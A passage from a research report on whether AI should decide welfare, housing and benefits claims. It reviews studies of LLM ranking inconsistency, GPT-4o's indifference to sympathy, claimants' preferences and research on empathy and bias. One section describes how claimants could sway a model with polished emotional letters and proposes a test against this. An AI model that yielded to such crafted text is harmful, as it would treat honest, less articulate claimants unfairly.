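For the comparisons, Pokharel and colleagues used ten pairs of households from an earlier study of 458 online volunteers. In each pair, one household would get transitional housing, which lasts longer and comes with more support, and the other would get an emergency shelter. Eight models made each choice ten times. The researchers recorded whether a model gave the scarce transitional place to the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again, which prioritizes vulnerability, or to the one at lower risk, where lasting success seems more likely.

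When given only the risk predictions, seven of the eight models consistently favoured the household at lower risk, and GPT-3.5 almost always favoured the one at higher risk. When given the households' circumstances without predictions, the models usually gave the same answer each time for the same pair, but did not follow one principle across the ten pairs. The volunteers had behaved in much the same way, but they had no expertise in homelessness, so the resemblance is not strong evidence that the models chose well.

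For the waiting lists, the researchers used 1,584 households' answers to official questionnaires from 2021 to 2024. The questions include where people sleep most often and how long they have been without a stable home. A model compared about 40 per cent of all possible pairs of households and chose which of the two to put first. A method called Rank Centrality then turned these choices into a full list. It works like a walk from household to household in which each step tends to lead to one that the model put first, and the households visited most often go to the top.

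The researchers ran the exercise twice with each of two small models. They compared the two lists using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the lists are unrelated. They also scored how well each list predicted which households had received intensive help. This score is the probability that a list ranks a household that got this help above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

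| Group | Households | Llama, first list against second | DeepSeek, first list against second | Prediction of help: official vulnerability score | Prediction of help: best model list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The low correlations between lists are the most serious result. A young person near the top of DeepSeek's first list could be almost anywhere on its second, even though nothing about that person had changed. The gaps in the comparisons are unlikely to explain this, because even in the smallest group the model compared each household with about 130 others.

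Pokharel and colleagues found that the answers with the most influence on the lists differed from run to run. Llama's first list of single adults placed people lower if they lived in a shelter or outdoors, while its second placed people higher if they moved between friends' couches and shelters. A question that someone had left blank also affected several lists, whereas a good caseworker might have asked why it was blank.

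The models' lists had almost no relation to the official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. This is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it appears, because the instructions said that providers consider need and available resources but did not mention the local policy of putting the most vulnerable households first. A model that favoured households for whom a place would do lasting good could understand every household and still rank them differently from the official scores. That preference would not explain a model producing a different list the next day, however.

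Agreement with caseworkers is also hard to interpret. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores predicted who got help much better than chance. Getting help depended partly on whether suitable housing was free that week. The official scores also have known faults, including racial bias. The experiment shows that these models did not reproduce caseworkers' choices, but it does not show that those choices were good.

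The models were also small and had not been trained for the task. To keep the questionnaires private, the researchers ran versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek with 7 or 8 billion parameters on their own computers. Larger models may not be as erratic, given the convergence that *Generative Gap Filling* found. But an agency with confidential files may face the same choice between privacy and the best available model.

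### Contradictions within a list and changes between lists

In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of inconsistency. The first is a circular triad, in which a model puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A. No list can respect all three choices, so the method that builds the list has to overrule one of them. For the second, the researchers measured how much the list changed when they ran the whole process again.

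To score the contradictions, they counted the circular triads and compared the total with the highest number possible:

ζ = 1 − (circular triads ÷ the most there could be)

A score of 1 means no contradictions and a score of 0 means as many as possible. Four households form four groups of three, of which at most two can be circular, so one circular group gives a score of 0.5. In a long list the score is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of all groups of three that are circular. If one group in ten is circular, the score is about 0.6. A model that chose at random in every pair would make about a quarter of the groups circular and score about 0.

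The researchers tested three small models on the three homelessness groups and on emergency hospital patients. Llama's answers contradicted each other least in all four sets. Qwen's lists changed least between runs in all four, but its answers contradicted each other most in three. An agency that checked only one of these measures could easily choose the wrong model for its purpose.

In the standard mathematical model of such choices, mistakes happen mainly between nearly equal cases. These make up a smaller share of a longer list, so the rate of contradictions should fall as lists grow. With the real households it stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the AI models also had trouble with cases that were not close.

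This is a fairness problem for a claimant even if no group does worse than another, because her place in the queue may depend on which contradiction the method happened to overrule. But even a perfect score would not show that a model understood anyone. Pokharel and colleagues point out that their measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent, and a list in alphabetical order would pass both tests.

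### Whether instructions or training can change the behaviour

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another attempt, by telling it directly to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran reported "little success" with such prompts in the January 2025 version of the paper, and "no success" in the revised abstract. The result is also some evidence against Véliz's charge that chatbots say whatever people prefer, because GPT-4o did not give its users what they asked for.

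*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by the chatbot Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, concludes that GPT-4o's strictness is "deeply embedded in its architecture". The experiment does not support this, because it showed only that the prompts failed. The researchers did not retrain the model. Language models with broadly similar architectures can behave very differently after different training, and several such models in the virtuous victim study did respond to sympathy.

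Other behaviour changed easily. In the St. Louis comparisons, most models moved towards a clear principle once the researchers added risk predictions to the household's circumstances. Telling a model what the law counts may likewise work better than telling it to be sympathetic, if GPT-4o set sympathy aside because it found no legal basis for it. An agency could tell the model that a parent's final illness can be good cause, and ask it to find the evidence for and against before it decides.

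Training a model on caseworkers' past decisions is riskier. The model would learn any insight they had, but also their prejudices and the effects of the shortages they worked under. In St. Louis, it might learn that families do not need housing when no suitable home is vacant. Decisions that reviewers had checked against the full facts would be better training data, but few agencies have many of them.

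### Why a system should not simply yield to moving stories

Giving more weight to suffering would make a model easier to manipulate. A program usually receives accounts of suffering as text, and a claimant can improve the text without changing the facts, for example by asking a chatbot to write it. If moving letters make the model more likely to approve a claim, advisers will soon find out which details work and pass them on. Caseworkers can be fooled too, but different caseworkers are fooled by different things, while a single model that decides every claim has the same weakness in all of them.

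A model that has learned to respond to emotional language would do the most harm to honest people who write badly. The woman gave her reason in one line, while a man with a weaker reason might submit two polished pages about his anguish. The model would favour the man, whereas an empathetic official would see that the woman could have the stronger reason even though she wrote less.

Researchers have begun to test how easily models can be swayed. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a model acting as judge reads the facts, the legal issue, and arguments for each side written by another model. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) studies how defendants' own statements affect simulated jurors. It notes that an earlier simulation used the facts from finished judgments, which left defendants so little to argue that many of them just kept apologizing.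 A realistic test therefore has to give defendants something to argue.

A useful test for a benefits agency would have two parts. First, the agency would keep the facts the same and rewrite the letter, from a bare line to a heartbreaking page. The result should not change. Second, it would keep the style the same and change the facts, for example by having the mother die a month before the woman began caring for someone else, or by removing the unfinished form from the log. The result should then change if the difference matters under the law. GPT-4o did well on something like the first part when it ignored the defendant's appeal. But a system that refused every late claim would also pass that part, so only the second can show whether the woman's circumstances affect the decision.

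## What claimants gain from being heard by a person

Suppose an agency's software passed both parts of that test and decided late claims more accurately than its caseworkers did. Someone might still object to letting it make the final decision. If it refused the claim of the woman whose mother had died, nobody at the agency would have taken in what had happened to her. The objector thinks this would wrong her even if the refusal were correct.

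### A hearing as something the state owes

On this version of the argument, the state owes anyone who faces a serious decision a hearing by someone who can understand what is at stake. Most people would think it wrong for a court to sentence a man without letting him speak, even if nothing he said could have changed the sentence. A claimant is in a similar position, because she cannot go to another welfare agency. By hearing her, the state accepts her right to speak about her life before making a decision that may upend it.

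The duty to hear claimants applies mainly to refusals, cuts and debts. Nobody needs a hearing to report a new address, and if software pays a claim in full within a minute, the claimant has little to complain about, even though no one listened to her. An agency could therefore let software approve claims without breaching the duty. Much of what human officials do now would breach it, since a caseworker who refuses a claim from the papers alone has not heard the claimant either.

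A supporter still has to show that the person who listens must also be the person who decides.

### Voice and respect

Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, rather than of the result. Psychologists study what makes people see a procedure as fair. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker reported that people in a dispute would let a third party make the final decision as long as they controlled how they presented their own case. Thibaut and Walker attributed this to self-interest, because presenting your own evidence helps you win. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later added that people take an official's treatment of them as a sign of their standing in the community. On this view, people value a hearing and ordinary courtesy even when neither brings them any money.

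Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested the two explanations in an experiment that gave students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some could comment only when it was too late to change it, and some could not comment at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest. But those who commented too late thought it fairer than those who never commented did, which self-interest alone cannot easily explain.

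The students had little to lose, so the result may not carry over to decisions that affect a family's rent. Such ratings also measure whether people feel fairly treated, which is different from whether the authority treats them fairly. For example, an agency could get good ratings by being polite to people while pursuing them for an unlawful debt.

### Coglianese on human listening

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts most of the case for automation. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he argues that American administrative law could accommodate agencies that leave most decisions to machine learning. Agencies must give reasons, but he thinks they could usually meet this requirement by explaining in general terms how a program works and showing that it works as intended. Similarly, an official who fines a food company for storing food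 too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate but doesn't have to explain how it works. Software also has no private interests to pursue at the public's expense.

*Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) raises the concern that an automated state could be accurate and accountable but cold, and illustrates the problem with two Supreme Court cases. *Goldberg v. Kelly* gave certain welfare recipients the right to an oral hearing before the government could end their benefits. *Mathews v. Eldridge* later set the usual test for how much procedure a person can demand, under which courts weigh the person's interest, the chance that more procedure would prevent a mistake, and the cost to the government. Cheap and accurate software does well on this test, which gives almost no weight to listening or concern.

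Coglianese proposes that agencies offer human contact alongside the automated process when a person has a lot at stake. Courts might eventually define a right to human empathy, which he prefers to a right to a human decision. He points out that human decisions often lack empathy, and that requiring them would mean accepting all the flaws of human judgement to keep one of its virtues. Among the 15 busiest judges in one Social Security office, for example, the share of claims granted ranged from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent.

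This proposal gives claimants a hearing without sacrificing accuracy, but a right to empathy would be hard to enforce. A court can check whether an official met the claimant and answered her main points, but it can't easily tell whether the official understood her. Coglianese also hopes automation will free officials to spend more time with the public, but agencies may not use the time that way. The savings from Robodebt, for example, depended on officials having fewer conversations with claimants.

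### Judges who could stand in the claimant's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people should keep the decision itself because, in a democracy, those who make decisions should be exposed to the effects of such decisions in their turn. They call this role-reversibility. A judge who could one day be in the defendant's place can think "there but for the grace of God", and the judgement becomes part of how a community governs itself. Their main example is the criminal jury, since any juror might one day be a defendant. They expect the usual defence of human judgement, that people catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin" as technology improves. But they suggest that even a more intelligent machine would not be qualified to judge until machines could also be defendants.

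The argument fits some welfare decisions better than others. An assessor in aged care will probably grow old and may need the same help. But an official who is a citizen by birth will never need permission to stay in the country, and one with a secure job and family money is unlikely to need a housing payment. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that the roles could be reversed in a "meaningful sense". Almost any human official meets that test if a bare possibility is enough, including the judges who upheld the ruinous Dutch debts, but many caseworkers fail it if they must be at real risk of needing the benefit.

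Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end could be restraint, since people who know that a harsh rule may one day apply to them have a reason to make it milder. Software has no interests that would tempt it to be harsh, so the people who most need this reason are the legislators and officials who write its rules, and they could remain subject to those rules. This is a good answer if role-reversibility matters for its effects, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that equals should judge one another whatever the effects.

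Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) hold something close to that view. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, they say their reason would stand even if machines became better in every utilitarian sense. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. That may be true, but the woman with the late claim needs a finding of good cause, not mercy, and their argument is no reason to keep a program from making that finding.

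### What claimants and non-claimants preferred

Arguments about what the state owes claimants should take some account of what claimants want. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 987 Americans whether a public servant or an AI program should handle an application for a benefit. The public servant would take eight weeks. The program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly refuse 5 to 30 per cent more people. Combining six speeds with six error levels gave 36 trade-offs. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program).

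About half of the participants, 506 people, answered from their own position. On average, saving a week made up for 2.4 percentage points of extra wrongful refusals. About a fifth of this group were claimants, who liked the program less than the others did in all 36 trade-offs, by an average of 5.9 points. The gap ranged from 0.3 to 12.8 points and was large when the program was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate. This suggests that claimants objected to more than the extra mistakes.

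The second study had 1,462 British participants, almost half of whom received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. They considered 20 trade-offs between speed and wrongful refusals, starting from a wait of four weeks. This time, saving a week made up for 5 percentage points of extra wrongful refusals, perhaps because a week was a quarter of the wait instead of an eighth. Claimants were again more averse to the program than the other participants, by 5.7 points.

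In one of the British trade-offs, the program was exactly as fast and as accurate as a public servant, so the answers come close to measuring how much people value a human decision-maker for its own sake. The average answer was 45.4, a mild preference for the person. Dong and colleagues also told some participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant. Participants believed this, but the possibility of appeal had no detectable effect on their preferences.

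The preprint, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), included only these two studies. The journal version added a third, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to accuracy, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. The study did not measure aversion to AI, because none of the options was a person. Its results do count against the assumption that people who need money care most about getting an answer quickly.

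A gap of about six points on a 100-point scale is modest. Dong and colleagues collected the first two sets of answers in 2022, before ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since. They also never offered a program that made fewer mistakes than public servants, which claimants might accept. The results don't show why claimants were more averse. Some may have wanted a person to listen, while others may have feared a program would accuse them of fraud.

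### How non-claimants misjudged claimants

The remaining participants answered from the other group's position. British participants earned an extra three pence for each guess within five points of the other group's true average. The table's last column, the true gap minus each group's average error, shows roughly how far people moved from their own group's view towards the other's.

| Study | Who was guessing | True gap between groups | Average error | Movement towards the other group |
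|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Claimants | 5.9 points | 4.8 too low | 1.1 points |
| US | Non-claimants | 5.9 points | 6.4 too high | None (−0.5) |
| UK | Claimants | 5.7 points | 0.9 too low | 4.8 points |
| UK | Non-claimants | 5.7 points | 4.2 too high | 1.5 points |

In the American study, each group guessed that the other's view was close to its own. In the British study, claimants' guesses closed most of the gap between their own view and that of non-claimants, while non-claimants' guesses closed only about a quarter of it. The non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, even when a correct guess earned them money.

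Dong and colleagues also checked whether some British non-claimants guessed better than others. They found no credible evidence that it helped to have claimed other benefits, to know a claimant or to expect to claim soon. The last result casts some doubt on the hope that role-reversibility will make officials more understanding. It does not refute Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose claim is about equality, not accuracy.

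The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse is weaker than the British figures suggest. In the preprint, Dong and colleagues wrote that non-claimants had no insight into claimants' preferences, but in the journal they say only that claimants' estimates were closer to the truth. In the third study, claimants misjudged how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants by 8.0 points, about as much as non-claimants misjudged how much speed mattered to claimants. Participants were also guessing attitudes to AI, not claimants' circumstances, which a caseworker who meets claimants every day may understand much better than these volunteers would. Still, an agency that wants to know whether claimants would accept a program should ask them rather than rely on its staff to guess.

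### The same words under a different label

Some of the value of being heard comes from believing that a person is listening. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies to accounts of their own emotional experiences. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human. Participants found the replies labelled human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They rated a reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped the supposed human. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

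*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar experiment with medical advice. Readers rated the advice as more empathic when it was labelled as written by a human rather than by AI, but the standardised difference was small, at 0.27. A reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label made no difference. Advice labelled as the work of a human and AI together was rated no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone. If claimants know that software drafted a letter, they may therefore give the caseworker who signs it little credit for her part in it.

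People do not always prefer a reply labelled as human. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that outside readers preferred AI replies to human ones even when they knew which was which. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people also felt more heard after a language model's replies than after those of human experts. A claimant might likewise prefer a thoughtful letter from a program to two curt lines from an official. But when people can choose who will respond to them, they often choose a person (*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*).

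Rubin and colleagues found that the effect of the AI label came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. That makes sense, because "I feel for you" means less if the writer feels nothing. The label might do much less to devalue an explanation of how the decision took account of the mother's illness, since the claimant can check the explanation against what she wrote. The experiments therefore give more support to having a person comfort claimants than to having a person make the decision.

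They also do not settle the moral question. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to a sceptic about AI empathy, argues that the value of empathy does not depend solely on the recipient's attitude, and that attitudes can change. If claimants came to feel fully heard by software, an argument based only on their feelings would no longer hold. An agency also cannot fairly get the benefit of the human label by hiding the software, because it would be deceiving people to make them feel respected.

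### Claimants who would rather deal with software

A caseworker who listens to claimants can also judge them, which some would prefer to avoid. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten applicants for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, all of whom had been rejected at least once. The applicants tried an assistant built on GPT-4o that explained the rules. Several had felt ashamed when dealing with officials, and some had felt self-conscious or guilty even when the official was neutral. One liked that you could ask a chatbot questions all day and "it's not gonna care". The chatbot's lack of feeling was an advantage here because the applicant did not have to worry about taking up someone's time.

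Another applicant said a caseworker had lied in their file about their earnings, and expected AI to be neutral. But the same person preferred to get information from caseworkers, who had experience and foresight. Others wanted a person for part of the process. One thought a language model could collect plain facts such as age and income, but wanted a human for the interview, where painful circumstances come up. Another feared that AI would be more likely to refuse people.

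Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these views are. The participants came from Reddit, nine of the ten had a degree, and the assistant did not decide anyone's claim. Still, the interviews show that a human hearing can be a burden as well as a benefit. If the state owes claimants a hearing for their own sake, it should let them decline it. A woman who would rather not describe her mother's death to a stranger should be able to type one line about it instead.

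### Listening without the power to change the result

One SNAP applicant said that applying online could never match talking to someone who would "give you an ear". Jo and colleagues point out that human officials decide the claim whether or not the applicant talks to anyone, so the applicant lacked a listener, not a human decision. This supports Coglianese's proposal, as does the finding that students valued speaking even when it was too late to change their target.

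But a hearing can also make matters worse. In the late 1970s, Robert Folger and colleagues described a "frustration effect", in which people who had a say and then got a bad result could be more resentful than people who had no say, especially if others agreed that the result was unfair. A claimant who has lost her rent money and whose family thinks the refusal is absurd may react more like these people than like the students.

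An Australian aged-care assessor can visit a man at home and understand exactly why he needs more help, but she cannot raise his level of funding. She can still make sure the tool records his answers correctly, explain the result and tell him how to challenge it. Her attention may also be valuable to him in itself, provided she is honest about what it can achieve. Letting him think the conversation might persuade her to raise his budget would be disrespectful, because he may then reveal humiliating details for nothing.

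An official who listens to a claimant can influence the final decision without making it. Suppose the woman who claimed late tells an official that she left the form unfinished because the hospital rang. If the official can add this to the record and require a fresh decision, the hearing can change the result even if software decides both times. If what she says can't reach the decision-maker, being heard may give her some comfort, but she would have more reason to want a brusque official who could reopen her claim.

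## When empathy makes decisions less fair

The time and money that an official gives one claimant are no longer available to the others. Some critics of empathy argue that officials who feel for the person in front of them tend to forget this, and so make worse decisions than officials who feel nothing. If the critics are right, the case against leaving the final decision to AI fails at its first step, the claim that these decisions need empathy, whatever machines can do.

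### The near, the similar and the visible

Paul Bloom, a psychologist, and Jesse Prinz, a philosopher, have each published a work called *Against Empathy*. Both object to affective empathy, or shared feeling. Bloom (2016) does not object to cognitive empathy, which he regards as a form of intelligence that is as useful to con men as to kind people. He compares affective empathy to a spotlight. It makes people kinder to whoever is in the beam, but they often point it in the wrong place, and it does not show them how many others are in the dark.

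Bloom says that people feel more for those who are attractive or of their own race. He describes a study in which male football fans lay in a brain scanner and watched another man receive electric shocks. Their empathic response dropped if they believed the man supported a rival team. He also cites experiments in which people cared more about one person than about eight when something drew their attention to the one as an individual. To show the effect on policy, he imagines a vaccine programme that kills one girl and saves many children. The public would probably demand that the programme end, because people can grieve with the girl's family but cannot empathise with a statistic about children who would otherwise have died.

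Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, adds that empathy is easy to manipulate. He cites research in which jurors gave harsher sentences when victims were visibly emotional and lighter ones when defendants showed regret. Some people show their feelings more readily than others, so visible emotion is a poor measure of how badly someone has suffered. Prinz also argues that we can know about a feeling without sharing it. If someone tells me that my remark hurt her, I can believe her and regret it without feeling hurt myself, and sharing her distress might even make me avoid her.

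Much of this evidence is only indirectly relevant to benefits decisions. Brain scans show how strongly people respond to a stranger's pain, but a caseworker who responds weakly to a claimant may still pay him correctly. *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) examined people's intention to help, which is closer to behaviour. In its first experiment, empathy had a stronger effect on this intention when the other person belonged to the same cultural group than when they belonged to a different one. The second experiment found the same pattern in groups that the researchers had created in the laboratory.

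These objections apply more strongly to affective empathy than to cognitive empathy. Bloom and Prinz should want officials like the caseworker who felt nothing for the woman whose mother was dying, but guessed why she had abandoned the form and phoned her.

### Moving one child up a waiting list

In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson and colleagues (1995) tested whether feeling empathy for one person makes people treat others unfairly. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill child on a waiting list for treatment that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately. If they did, children who were in greater need or had waited longer would get help later.

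The researchers told some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. In the objective group, 33 per cent moved her up the list, compared with 73 per cent of those who imagined her feelings.

Both groups heard the same interview, so the second group had no extra information about Sheri. Empathy did not sway everyone, since more than a quarter of those who imagined her feelings left the list alone. A third of the objective group also moved her, which suggests that telling people to stay objective is a weak safeguard when they have heard from only one child.

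In another experiment, participants decided which of two people would get a pleasant task and which an unpleasant one. Participants led to empathise with one of them were more likely to favour that person, even though they agreed with the other participants that favouring someone was less fair and less moral. Empathy had outweighed their idea of fairness without changing it. An agency therefore cannot expect to solve the problem just by reminding staff to treat claimants equally.

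### Why a care budget works the same way

Any service with a fixed budget has a waiting list like Sheri's, even if no one writes it down. In Australian aged care, moving one person from level 3 to level 4 costs $7,932 a year. Three such increases cost $23,796, more than the $22,537 needed to provide a year of level 3 care to someone who has no care. An assessor who could raise people's levels would meet the three people who got more care, but probably never the person who had to wait. Neither she nor that person would know that her decisions had caused the wait.

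*Paradoxes of person‐centred care* uses Batson's experiments to warn health workers that empathy can make decisions less fair. Empathy motivates people strongly, but it often makes them focus on one individual and forget the rest. In *Empathy-induced altruism*, Batson and Ahmad (2009) even claim that it can sometimes threaten the collective good more than self-interest does. One plausible reason is that colleagues would condemn an assessor who took money from the budget for himself, but might admire one who bent the criteria for a sick man.

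The comparison with Sheri's list is limited because a real list may be wrong. The researchers made it clear that the children above Sheri had stronger claims, so moving her up could only make the list less fair. But if a formula has underestimated how fast a woman's disease will progress, an assessor who raises her level corrects a mistake, and the people who wait longer as a result had no better claim to the money. The assessor may feel just as much sympathy when the formula is right, so she needs evidence about the woman's condition to tell whether it is wrong.

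### Which clients officials favour

Caseworkers constantly have to choose whom to help first. Jilke and Tummers (2018), in *Which Clients Are Deserving of Help?*, asked American teachers to choose between invented students who differed in several ways. The students' need for help influenced the teachers most, and hard work mattered less. The finding about need supports the case for human judgement, because most welfare programmes also aim to help people in need. The preference for hard workers is more worrying if caseworkers share it, because a severely depressed claimant may look lazy.

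In *Deciding to Discipline*, Schram, Soss and colleagues (2009) gave welfare case managers in Florida descriptions of invented clients who had broken a rule, and asked whether to cut their benefits as a penalty. Some descriptions included a discrediting detail, such as an earlier penalty. Such details made case managers more likely to punish Black and Latina clients, but not white ones. State records showed the same pattern for Black clients, while the results for Latinas were mixed.

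The officials gave white clients a second chance more readily than others, as Bloom and Prinz would predict. But the researchers did not measure empathy, and a racial stereotype could lead an official who felt no empathy to do the same. If empathy was the cause, removing it would make the case managers treat everyone as harshly as they treated Black clients. That would be more equal, but it would help no clients and only save the agency money. It would be much better to make treatment equal by extending the same understanding to Black clients.

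### Two judges in the same building

The largest differences between officials come from asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges, along with decisions by asylum officers and appeal bodies. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. The courts generally assigned cases at random, so differences in the strength of the cases are unlikely to explain the gap.

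Across the country, female judges granted asylum in about 54 per cent of cases and male judges in 37 per cent. Judges who had worked for the immigration enforcement agency granted it less often than others.

In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office used decisions up to 2014 to estimate how much the chance of asylum would vary between judges for an applicant with the same measured characteristics. The chance varied by 47 percentage points for people who had applied on their own initiative and by 57 points for people who asked for asylum as a defence against deportation. The differences therefore extended beyond a few extreme judges in Miami.

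These studies do not show that empathy causes the differences. An asylum judge must decide whether an applicant is telling the truth and whether her fear is "well founded", and judges may disagree about either because they read the law differently or distrust people to different degrees. The figures also do not show which Miami judge was closer to the right answer. If most of the Colombians had good claims, the judge who refused 95 per cent of them may have had too little empathy. The figures do count against the idea that human understanding leads officials to similar conclusions about similar people, as do the widely differing social security judges Coglianese mentions.

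### Bias and noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) distinguish two kinds of error. Bias pushes decisions in one direction on average. Noise is scatter, as when officials give different answers to the same question. The Florida case managers showed bias against Black clients, while the gap between the Miami judges is an example of noise.

When the correct answer is known, the two add up in a simple way:

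average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the decisions, which measures how far they spread around their own average. The table uses four invented claimants who each need 20 hours of care a month.

| Who decides | Hours awarded | Bias | Noise² | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 14, 18, 22, 26 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
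| Office B | 10, 14, 18, 22 | −4 | 20 | 36 |
| Program | 16, 16, 16, 16 | −4 | 0 | 16 |

The program is clearly better than Office B. Its awards are just as low on average, but it does not leave anyone with 10 hours. A program trained on Office B's past decisions might reproduce the office's bias without the scatter in the same way.

The comparison with Office A is harder. The program has the lower average squared error, but it gives every claimant too little, while Office A awards the correct total and gives two of the four more than they need. Squared error treats an extra hour as equally bad as a missing one. That is reasonable for an agency with a fixed budget, since the extra hours come out of another claimant's care. But the person who needed 20 hours gets fewer than that from the program, and would have got 22 from a human official.

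The same human tendency can cause either noise or bias. Suppose every official favours claimants who resemble him. If the officials come from many backgrounds, a claimant's result will depend on which of them gets her file, so the effect will be mostly noise. If nearly all of them come from one background, the office will be biased towards claimants from that background. Hiring a more varied staff would then reduce the bias, but it would not make any official fairer.

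### Whether compassion is fairer than shared feeling

Bloom's alternative to empathy is compassion, which he thinks can motivate people without making them share anyone's pain. He wants doctors to understand their patients and care about them, but argues that doctors who feel their patients' suffering will burn out. In a Boston Review debate, he said it was almost certainly a mistake to think that compassion and empathy come as "a package". Prinz prefers concern. Somebody who shared a drug user's pleasure after another dose would be happy, while somebody concerned for her would worry. Prinz thinks concern can also extend to whole groups and depends less on closeness and similarity, but he says he will not develop the case for this.

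Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on Bloom's article *Empathy and its discontents*, argue that compassion is biased too. They say a drop in compassion, not in shared feeling, explains why people give more to one child than to many. They accept that compassion training may sometimes carry less risk of apathy than empathy training, but this does not show that it makes people fairer.

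Batson's experiment also supports their reply. He defined empathy as an emotional response that focuses on another person and fits her perceived welfare. This is close to what this report calls compassion, and the paper's subtitle is "When Compassion and Justice Conflict". Prinz (2011) remarks in *Is empathy necessary for morality* that Batson's "empathy" might be better described as concern. If so, the best-known experiment used against empathy is evidence against the alternatives that Bloom and Prinz recommend.

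Taking emotion out of the decision would not remove every bias either. Västfjäll and colleagues point out that people often prefer saving 20 lives out of 25 to saving 22 out of 300, because they give more weight to the proportion saved than to the number. They attribute this preference to poor cost-benefit analysis, and the tendency to help compatriots first to a sense of responsibility for them.

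### Directing empathy at everyone affected

Other philosophers think people can correct empathy without giving it up. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, concede that empathy cannot cope with large numbers and naturally favours people who are close. But they argue that reason can partly direct it, because empathy involves imagining what others feel, and people can do this deliberately. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, also defends a role for regulated empathy.

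One sentence from the researchers changed what many of Batson's participants did, which shows that empathy responds to instructions. Nobody asked them to imagine the children above Sheri on the list, so we don't know whether they would then have treated all the children fairly or just felt torn. Neuroscientists have found that people who gave a kidney to a stranger respond more strongly than others to the suffering of distant people. This shows that empathy for strangers is possible, although such donors are very unusual and may have been different long before they decided to donate.

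Training can change how ordinary people behave, at least on tests. In *The Efficacy of Empathy Training*, Teding van Berkhout and Malouff (2016) combined 18 randomised trials and found a moderate improvement in empathy, with a standardised difference of 0.63. This does not show whether the people who improved became fairer.

A trial in American schools gives better evidence on fairness. Okonofua, Goyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Scalable Empathic-Mindset Intervention Reduces Group Disparities in School Suspensions*, randomly assigned 66 teachers, who taught 5,822 students, to an online exercise of about an hour on students' perspectives or to a comparison exercise. In the comparison group, the suspension rate over the year was 10.6 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic students than for their peers. Among students of the trained teachers, the gap was 5.9 points. This is strong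 evidence that empathy does not always make treatment less equal, although 66 teachers is a modest number.

Unlike a teacher who decides not to send a student home, an aged-care assessor with a fixed budget can only give one person more by giving someone else less, and she cannot imagine the lives of the more than 100,000 people waiting for help. An agency could show her the files of the next two people in the queue before she approves an increase. That might make her decisions fairer in a similar way to the trained teachers' decisions, but nobody seems to have tested it on assessors, and reading two more files per case would lengthen the queue.

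### Guidelines that limit sympathy

Västfjäll and colleagues hope that policies and institutions can use people's emotional responses while keeping decisions in line with people's values. The usual method is guidelines, which set out which circumstances officials should count and roughly how much, and may require officials to give reasons for any departure.

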